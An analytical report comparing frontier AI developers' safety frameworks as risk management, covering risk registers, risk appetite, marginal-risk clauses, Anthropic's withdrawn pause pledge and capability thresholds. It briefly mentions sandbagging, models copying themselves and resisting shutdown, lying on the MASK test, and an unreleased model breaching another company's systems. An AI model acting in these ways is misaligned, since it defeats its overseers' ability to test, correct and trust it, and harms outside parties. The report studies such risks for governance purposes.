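Risks that do not meet the criteria can become Research Categories, for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests. The five categories include sandbagging (when a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of these categories and can recommend a change to the framework.

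The measurability criterion led OpenAI to move nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to the research list when it revised the framework in April 2025. The company explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It did not think the risks had become less serious, and it expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. A risk register would normally keep such an entry and mark its rating as uncertain, because being hard to test does not make a risk smaller. The research list is also a form of tracking, and OpenAI still plans stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have a capability on it. But the company promises to test at each covered deployment only for capabilities on the tracked list.

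OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It explained that the category did not fit its criteria, since the framework is for severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and argued that many of the problems need societal solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. This is a fairly good way to close a register entry, because the company gave a reason and said how it would handle the risk outside the framework. It did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed, or who would be responsible for the risk afterwards.

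Thirteen months later, the risk returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements and uses a much lower bar for harm in it, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The other three risks each have three tiers, with descriptions and examples, but harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

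The company therefore tracks manipulation in one document but not the other. This isn't improper, since the two lists serve different purposes, but a single register would have prevented the confusion by giving manipulation one entry, with one owner and a note of which rules apply to it. Companies also disagree about whether manipulation belongs on such a list. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation by December 2025, and NVIDIA's included persuasion.

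Anthropic's list has also changed, with less explanation in the policy itself. METR's December 2025 edition listed the threat models in the version then in force as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research and development, and cyber operations. The threshold table in the July 2026 version has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber operations or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may still cover these in its Risk Reports, which must include at least the listed threat models and state the criteria for choosing them. Neither omission appears in the changelog at the end of the policy, which refers readers to a separate post for the February rewrite.

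Identifying a risk that nobody has thought of is harder than closing an entry in a risk register. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version has a more general "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies made almost no commitments on identifying unknown risks.

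### Is it only a matter of names?

A developer could answer that this is a dispute about labels. Companies with hundreds of risks need a register to keep track of them, but a safety framework covers only three or four, and its managers are unlikely to overlook one as prominent as biological weapons. A detailed report on each risk is more useful than a row in a spreadsheet. One senior officer can reasonably own all the risks, and may have more power to stop a release than four less senior owners would.

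This argument mostly succeeds for Anthropic. Its policy provides for regular ratings, safeguards, actions and a responsible officer, and the result could reasonably be called a register. The argument succeeds in part for OpenAI, which has published the elements of a register, but across two frameworks and a series of reports on individual deployments. Someone inside the company would have to put them together. The argument fails for the other ten developers, judging by their published wording. Their frameworks list risks and safeguards, and some include a rating method, but they do not describe a record of where each risk stands now.

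The argument also relies on the list being short. Each broad risk contains many smaller ones, as Meta's scenarios show, and some can grow while others shrink. A filter may become better at stopping requests about known pathogens while a new way round the account checks goes unnoticed. A company with only one officer in charge of all catastrophic risk needs an internal record of who is dealing with the account checks, and that record would be its real risk register.

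There are signs that such records exist, at least for information security. OpenAI lists certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, among its safeguards. The standard requires an organisation to assess its information security risks, identify their owners and keep documentation, so OpenAI very probably has something like a register for risks such as the theft of model weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, with an approach aligned to the same standard. Misuse by paying customers and misaligned models are outside the usual scope of information security, so neither fact is much evidence of similar records for those risks.

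Fuller versions of the public documents may also name risk owners and give dates for planned fixes. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU code of practice. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a version that may omit sensitive details.

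## Safety frameworks: how much risk do developers say they accept?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have each described the harms they most want to prevent, and OpenAI and xAI quantify them in deaths and dollars. None is known to have published a maximum acceptable probability for any of these harms. Each therefore gets the grade "partial elements only" on risk appetite.

| Developer and version | Harm described | Published limit on its probability | Condition for going ahead |
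| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident | None, although OpenAI estimates probabilities | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" |
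| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms | None | The benefits justify the risks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, amended April 2026 | Severe harm, described through capability levels | None found | The company determines that the risk is acceptable |
| Meta, July 2025 | Numbered catastrophic outcomes | None | The model gives no significant help towards a threat scenario |
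| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | None for the harm itself | Test scores stay within set limits |

The Meta and xAI rows describe the framework versions that the Future of Life Institute used when it compared developers' stated risk tolerances in late 2025. Either company may have changed its wording since then.

### What a severity figure leaves open

OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers a loss of $200 billion. Multiplying the loss by its yearly probability gives the expected loss per year:

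- At 1 in 10,000, it is $200 billion × 0.0001 = $20 million.
- At 1 in 100, it is $200 billion × 0.01 = $2 billion.

The severity definition alone permits both, although one is a hundred times the other. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 0.1% in the safer case and nearly 10% in the other. Expected loss is a crude measure, because no AI developer could easily pay $200 billion in a single year, but it shows how widely risk can vary under the same definition.

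A developer with a lower severity figure may still accept more risk. Suppose xAI accepted a 1 in 10 chance per year of a $1 billion loss. Its expected annual loss would be $100 million, five times that of a company that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing $200 billion. The severity figures mainly show which harms a framework covers. For comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

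Developers that refer to likelihood describe it in words rather than numbers. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a "meaningful risk" of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. For both, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the standard for High capabilities very vague and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. Amazon's and Microsoft's standards are similarly vague, and two careful executives could apply any of the three companies' standards to the same model and reach opposite decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks, and Microsoft asks whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms.

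### How close each developer comes to a limit

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has most of the parts of a risk appetite statement. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk, and adds safety margins. If the risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

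A company that follows this procedure must have some idea of how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI has not published its probability estimates or the level it compares them with. It may have a precise internal limit, or its executives may judge each case separately. The public text is consistent with both.

Meta's framework has the clearest link between risk levels and decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta can release a model at the moderate level, where the model gives no significant help towards any of the threat scenarios. At the high level, the model gives significant help but could not uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta does not release it. At the critical level, the model could uniquely enable at least one complete scenario, and Meta stops development. The required decision at each level is clear, but "significant" has no numerical definition.

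xAI does use numbers, but they measure how its models behave in tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. They must also be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. The institute found that neither limit was tied to a specific threat scenario.

To turn the biology and chemistry limit into a limit on harm, xAI would need to know how many people try to misuse the model, how often they try and what they could do with an answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once may refuse every similar request, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The limit is not a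 risk appetite, but it is still useful for detecting when a model's safeguards have become worse.

Google DeepMind says that the September 2025 version of its safety framework provides for "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This is valuable because somebody has to reach a conclusion instead of only reporting test results, but it doesn't show outsiders what would make a risk unacceptable. The company is least definite about misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute describes the framework's approach to misalignment as exploratory. A model that reached the lower of two levels of reasoning ability would need automated monitoring, and the company was still working out what to do at the higher level.

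This partial exemption for misalignment leaves one of the hardest risks to reverse without a limit. The exemption is understandable, since nobody has much experience of controlling misaligned models, but a bank that could not yet measure a new type of loss would more often set a cautious temporary limit than no limit.

Anthropic deliberately puts no number on "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it refers to events with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Its Risk Reports must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

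Risk appetite, as COSO defines it, concerns the risk that an organisation accepts in pursuit of value, so it allows for weighing risks against benefits. But a board normally decides how much risk it will take before managers propose a particular product, whereas Anthropic's leaders weigh risks against benefits when they already have the models and know what they would lose by withdrawing them. A larger expected benefit could then justify a larger risk without anyone having to admit to raising the limit.

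### Marginal-risk clauses

Several frameworks let a developer take competitors' models into account when judging its own. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

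Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A competitor then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 60%. Attackers can use the competitor's model instead, so OpenAI's stronger filters prevent less harm than before but still frustrate biologists who have legitimate questions. OpenAI could lower its rate to 65% and remain more protective than its competitor. Whether the overall risk would rise meaningfully depends on how many attackers would otherwise have failed, which is very difficult to find out.

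Developers have a reasonable case for such clauses. OpenAI argues that a competitor's unsafe release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard for long without common industry or international standards. It also points out that a fixed baseline ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

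The limit then depends on the least careful competitor. The Forum calls the gradual result "risk creep". If each new model could raise the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 10% of its current level without anyone calling the increase meaningful, every release would pass the test, but ten models would multiply the probability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A probability of 1 in 1,000 would become roughly 1 in 385.

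Some frameworks combine fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless. The level of safeguards that the danger requires can still change. In mid-2025, Anthropic likewise used a fixed 2023 baseline for risk before safeguards and allowed competitors' behaviour to affect the safeguards. This combination is better than a single moving baseline because the company still has to acknowledge the danger before it relaxes its safeguards.

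Meta's baseline moves at an earlier stage, when it assesses what a model enables. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Once a competitor's model enables a threat scenario, Meta's next model may no longer "uniquely" enable it, so it might not reach the critical level. Amazon and Microsoft also compare the help a model gives with what existing tools provide.

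Google's clause was broader. In the early 2025 version that the Forum reviewed, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would have much less social value if only some developers applied them. That is plausible for protecting model weights, because a thief who can steal an equivalent model elsewhere gains little from breaking into Google. But the wording does not specify which competitors would have to adopt similar protocols, or how many, so Google could invoke the clause in almost any market.

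### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to pause. GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to do this regardless of what its competitors do. The July 2026 version keeps this change.

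Anthropic presents the problem as one of collective action. The total risk depends on several developers, and if only the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

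Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what other developers do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, it still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For the industry, it recommends a stricter standard, which requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it can't guarantee that against attackers who keep adapting.

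Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall safety. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

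These commitments are narrower than they may appear. Anthropic uses "highly capable" for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could design a new biological weapon but did not cross this threshold would not trigger either commitment to delay. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which is a much weaker promise than committing to one. An April 2026 revision made clear that it might pause outside the listed situations.

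Critics object most strongly to the idea that little has changed. In a discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter argues that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, it could have said so in the original policy. They also reject the claim that the old policy was unclear about the conditions for a pause.

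The older policy was somewhat more conditional than either side suggests. Anthropic now describes it as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. But the Frontier Model Forum found that the version in force in mid-2025 let Anthropic reconsider its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would still have had to keep more conservative safeguards than the competitor and argue for regulation.

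That earlier exception was much narrower than the current policy because it applied only if a particular competitor reached a particular threshold. Anthropic can now continue without the safeguards it recommends for the industry whether or not that happens. The critics are right that this is a large change. Anthropic's reason for it is still serious, especially when a competitor is close behind and would release a similar model within weeks. The reason is less convincing when Anthropic is ahead, which is presumably why it kept a commitment to delay then. But a company under commercial pressure may be a poor judge of when its lead has ended.

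### How OpenAI's limits changed

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defines harm more precisely than the 2023 version, but is vaguer about how much risk may remain after safeguards. The 2023 version defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many" with thousands. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, whereas the 2025 version requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm.

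OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework contains one firm requirement to stop development. If a model reaches a Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model with a Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one.

By August 2026, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, before publishing a new version, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement covered the stronger safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so these events do not show that OpenAI ignored the stop. But the company specified the standard at about the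 time it needed to apply it. A limit is more credible when a company sets it before knowing which product it will delay, because nobody can yet adjust it to fit that product.

### Who approves the limit and who hears of a breach

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. Risk appetite statements are normally approved in a similar way, but this policy does not specify an amount of risk.

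The chief executive and the officer also decide whether the risk described in a Risk Report is acceptable, and normally inform the board and the trust afterwards. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust. If it has also concluded that the industry-wide risk is high, the report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation. The report must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. Anthropic can still change its limit under these rules, but it is harder to do so without others noticing.

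OpenAI gives its board a less direct role in changing its frameworks. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight", which does not clearly require their approval. It publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of an update.

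The rules for individual decisions may also have become more flexible. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's November account of its practice, a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage, but the determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The post is for the general public, so the wording could be loose. If it is exact, some decisions no longer need to reach the group.

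OpenAI's published rules set no numerical limit on residual risk, so there is no formal breach for anyone to report. If the chief executive accepts a residual risk that an adviser considers ten times too high, the rules treat this as a decision within the chief executive's authority, though the board may reverse it. Under a conventional appetite statement, managers would have to tell the board that the risk was above the limit and ask for permission to continue.

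The existing reporting rules mostly concern compliance with the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of possible violations and gives its board an update every quarter. It tells the board promptly if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. Its Risk Reports must also include lapses in safeguards. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting level of risk was acceptable. OpenAI also promises to investigate possible violations of its Preparedness Framework and correct them, but the framework includes no comparable promise to notify the board or the public.

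The Frontier Model Forum says companies should not decide alone which risks and benefits are acceptable, and that the final decision requires public debate, a range of stakeholders and suitable governance. Until those are in place, a few executives at each company decide for people who would bear much of the harm and have no say in the decision.

### Would a number be false precision?

Developers have good reasons to distrust a figure such as "no more than 1 in 1,000 per year". Nuclear engineers can often estimate the probability of an accident from component failure records, but AI developers have no comparable history, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Much of the risk also comes from deliberate misuse. Unlike failing components, attackers look for ways around safeguards, so an estimate can become outdated as soon as somebody finds a new method.

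A numerical risk limit could make matters worse. Staff who know the limit may adjust a doubtful assumption until the estimate falls just below it, and the board may trust the result because it looks scientific. Anthropic has already found some fixed figures hard to maintain. In 2024, it dropped a rule that required a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a capability threshold, explaining that the science was not mature enough for anyone to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

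These objections are stronger against a single exact estimate of risk than against a limit. A limit is the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, and the board can choose one even if nobody can measure the risk precisely. Imprecise measurement is a reason to leave a larger margin below the limit.

Developers can also assign probabilities to qualitative scenarios. A company could describe one scenario in which a small group with basic training uses the company's model in a biological attack that causes more than 1,000 deaths, rather than calculate the chance of every possible biological attack. Experts could then estimate the scenario's probability as a broad range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year. This is close to what Campos and colleagues propose when severity is hard to quantify. The range would be wide, but a board with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would know that the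 evidence did not yet show the risk to be acceptable.

The company would also need a rule for such cases. OpenAI already has one for capabilities. In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as though it had. It could apply the same caution to probabilities and hold back a model when the upper end of a credible range is above the limit. This would sometimes delay a safe model, and the board could decide openly whether the delay was justified.

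Developers also accept uncertain numbers when they find them useful. Anthropic defines one part of its threshold for automated research as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and has revised the definition as problems came up. OpenAI says it already estimates the probability of several severe harms. A company that makes such estimates has little basis for calling a limit in the same terms meaningless. It could still have good reasons not to publish the limit, including legal liability and the alarm an honest figure might cause.

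## Safety frameworks: do capability thresholds work as risk indicators?

Capability thresholds partly function as key risk indicators (KRIs). The developer decides in advance which finding about a model will trigger which action. But most developers describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers, can change the tests behind them, and publish few lower warning levels. Managers can use such a threshold to recognize a danger that has arrived, but it seldom gives them early warning.

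### From a scenario to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers get from a possible catastrophe to a threshold. In the biological example below, the trigger and safeguards come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the abilities and tests come from the 30 December version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025).

1. Analysts describe a scenario, such as someone with basic technical training creating and releasing a known pathogen. They can start from the catastrophe and ask how a model might help, or start from what models can do and ask what could go wrong.
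2. They work out which abilities would enable the scenario. xAI lists steps with which its models should not give substantial help, including planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, acquiring pathogens and carrying out certain laboratory methods.
3. The developer tests for these abilities. In BioLP-bench, one of xAI's tests, the model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.
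4. Staff compare the results with a trigger level. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.
5. If the model has reached the trigger, the developer applies safeguards. OpenAI requires security controls, and protection against misuse before it releases the model.

The weakest part of using capability thresholds as risk indicators is the connection between test results and thresholds. A score on BioLP-bench, for example, does not establish whether a model would give a novice meaningful help. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping between thresholds and specific tests at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff therefore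 have to decide for each model whether its test results mean it has reached a threshold.

| Part | In a KRI | In a typical capability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | The same metric each time | Tests that the developer can change, plus expert judgement |
| Trigger | A preset value | A description of an ability |
| Frequency | A fixed interval | Often a model release rather than a date |
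| Owner | A named manager | A senior officer or an internal group |
| Escalation | A preset action and a report to senior managers | Stronger safeguards and a review before release |

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from each capability threshold. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. It also thought predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. These are good reasons, but directors can't follow a trend if they see a different test each time.

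OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, assigned ownership most clearly. It made the Preparedness team responsible for evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for sending the Safety Advisory Group regular reports with the latest evidence so that the company could plan ahead. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

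### Who calls them key risk indicators?

The term "key risk indicator" usually comes from assessors. No developer appears to use it in its safety framework, and the current Anthropic and xAI frameworks do not contain it. Regulators have given companies little reason to adopt it. In the passages that METR quotes, the EU code of practice refers to "systemic risk tiers" and California's law to "thresholds".

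The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June comes closest to describing a key risk indicator (KRI). The company designates risk owners, who monitor for serious incidents through several channels, including real-time "alerting of threshold breaches". A KRI should work this way, with a measure, a trigger and someone who is alerted, but xAI does not publish the thresholds.

Assessors use the term "key risk indicator" (KRI) for different things. The Future of Life Institute counted two KRIs for each risk area at Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning their capability thresholds, but at Meta it applied the term to threat scenarios. Campos and colleagues treat a capability threshold as the trigger value of a KRI, which fits standard usage better because a KRI is a metric. Meta's scenario in which small groups carry out complex laboratory procedures is an outcome, so Meta would still need a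 test to measure how close its models were to enabling it. A developer does not earn the grade "tool named" just because an assessor calls something a KRI.

### Words and numbers

Most thresholds depend on a qualitative term such as "meaningful". Microsoft rates the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as high if a model gives "a meaningful uplift" to an expert working towards a novel threat, or to someone with a science education working towards a known one. Google DeepMind's threshold for these weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". METR quotes Microsoft as preferring qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing.

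The flexibility becomes a problem when a model nears a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had expected predefined thresholds to be clear coordination points for the industry, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead.

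Developers may use more precise triggers internally than they publish. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities of concern and shared it only with selected organisations.

Numerical triggers are rarer. METR singles out xAI and Magic for their emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic include figures in their triggers for automated research.

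| Developer | Trigger | What it measures | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | A safeguard | In the December 2025 framework, absent from the June 2026 one |
| xAI | The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK test | A tendency of the model, as a rough proxy for risk | In the December 2025 framework, absent from the June 2026 one |
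| OpenAI | A generational improvement in models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A risk that has begun to materialise | In the April 2025 framework |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Capability, and so risk | In the July 2026 policy |
| Anthropic | AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research | A risk that has begun, or that the company expects | In the July 2026 policy |

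xAI's limit on restricted queries is a key control indicator (KCI), because it measures how well the model and its filters refuse. A developer could meet it with a very dangerous model, provided that the filters worked. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model's biology capabilities significantly exceeded human expert baselines. A further improvement would not in itself change the answer rate, although each answer that slipped through would be worth more to an attacker. xAI's December framework also listed tests of dangerous ability, including BioLP-bench and a virology test, but set no limit on any of them.

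The MASK limit is closer to a risk measure. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and xAI used it as a proxy for loss of control. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit is also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

Even so, the MASK limit had the formal parts of a KRI: a repeatable test, a preset value and an implied action (holding back deployment). xAI applied it less strictly than its wording suggests. The rule had no exception for coding models, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that the company did not regard Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results as a serious concern because it expected people to use the model mainly for coding.

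xAI planned in December to add more thresholds, but by the end of June both existing limits had gone. The current framework mentions risk tiers for each category without setting them out. xAI may now have better thresholds internally than it ever published, or it may have none with a number attached.

OpenAI's one-fifth trigger is a performance indicator in Beasley and colleagues' terms because it measures an outcome. If a generational improvement took ten months in 2024, a model would reach the Critical level for self-improvement when the next one took two months. OpenAI would have to complete at least one generation at that speed to observe that the trigger had been met.

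Anthropic's doubling trigger is more forward-looking, since it applies if the company either observes or expects the faster rate. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in what it calls effective compute, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares the pace with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

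Anthropic narrowed the trigger in a July 2026 revision. It would not consider the threshold crossed if automation greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, because overall progress might well continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement, but it would be a poor indicator of how much a company depends on AI systems to do its research. xAI's December framework mentioned a simpler measure, the share of the company's code that its models write, but set no trigger for it. The June version no longer includes this measure.

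### How often developers must test

Anthropic removed its fixed testing interval in two steps. In October 2024, it replaced the three-month rule with a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after initial training. The May 2025 version of its policy still had a section on preliminary and comprehensive assessments, but Anthropic dropped that section in version 3.0, adopted in February 2026. Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports to include test results but sets no separate interval for running the tests.

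Unlike a fixed calendar, the compute rule would have brought tests forward automatically when effective compute grew quickly, which is when a company most needs them. At Anthropic's illustrative ninefold yearly gain, effective compute would grow only threefold in six months, so the six-month limit would normally come first. At 81 times a year, it would reach the fourfold trigger in about 3.8 months.

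xAI has moved in the other direction. METR found no stated timing in its framework in 2025. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and evaluates models before wider deployment. It "may" run smaller evaluations after an update, a serious incident or a change that increases risk. A year is a long interval when several models can appear within it, so the tests before deployment matter more.

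OpenAI ties its testing to deployments. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the company's automated tests as a way to test more often, but doesn't commit to an interval in weeks or months. According to METR's December 2025 review, every other framework except Cohere's and NVIDIA's states some timing for testing.

Testing at each release makes sense when the model changes, but it is poorly timed for risks that change while the model stays the same.

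### What capability tests leave out

The number of people who get decisive help from a model in a given quarter is roughly *n* × (1 − *s*) × *p*, where *n* is the number of attempts at misuse, *s* is the share that safeguards stop, and *p* is the chance that the model's help is enough. Capability tests measure only something related to *p*. Suppose, with invented figures, that attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while the share stopped falls from 90% to 80%. The number that get through rises from 100 to 600, so the risk is six times as high even though the model's test scores are unchanged.

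Developers have information about attempts to misuse AI. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI was seeing more of them in November 2026. A monthly count would be easy to track, although it would also rise when the company got better at detecting misuse. No published framework appears to set a number of attempts at which a developer must act.

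The thresholds assume a fixed level of attacker skill. OpenAI's High level assumes a novice, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A capability test cannot detect whether more such teams exist, or whether novices have started sharing a reliable way to get around the filters.

Some developers measure safeguard failures, but the results depend on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports almost no violations in chat but a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model refuses harmful tasks when acting as an agent. A limit on chat violations alone would have missed the failures on agent tasks. The Future of Life Institute found no numerical performance criteria in the safeguards that Anthropic required in 2025.

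Other industries often use staff workload as a risk indicator, since tired or overstretched people miss things. AI developers could track overdue evaluations or flagged conversations waiting for human review. Anthropic came close to this in 2024, when it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. It began to track these gaps systematically, but did not publish a number of gaps that would delay a decision.

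Security events suit conventional indicators best. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and restricting any staff device that fell behind on critical updates. The device rule has a measure, a trigger and an automatic action, so it is a better-formed indicator than most capability thresholds, though for a much smaller risk. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring across its development process in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached another company's systems (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

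### Indicators in all but name?

A developer could reasonably argue that the missing name doesn't matter. It tests its models, compares the results with a level it chose beforehand, knows which safeguards must follow and sends the decision to senior people. The Frontier Model Forum values this if-then structure because it avoids building safeguards too early or too late. Standard risk management also allows qualitative measures.

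The argument that capability thresholds work as key risk indicators (KRIs) holds for the trigger and the action. It holds less well for early warning, which is the purpose of a KRI. A company gets a warning only if it also measures capability levels below the threshold. Otherwise, it finds out when the model reaches the threshold, and must then either hold the model back or build the safeguards in a hurry.

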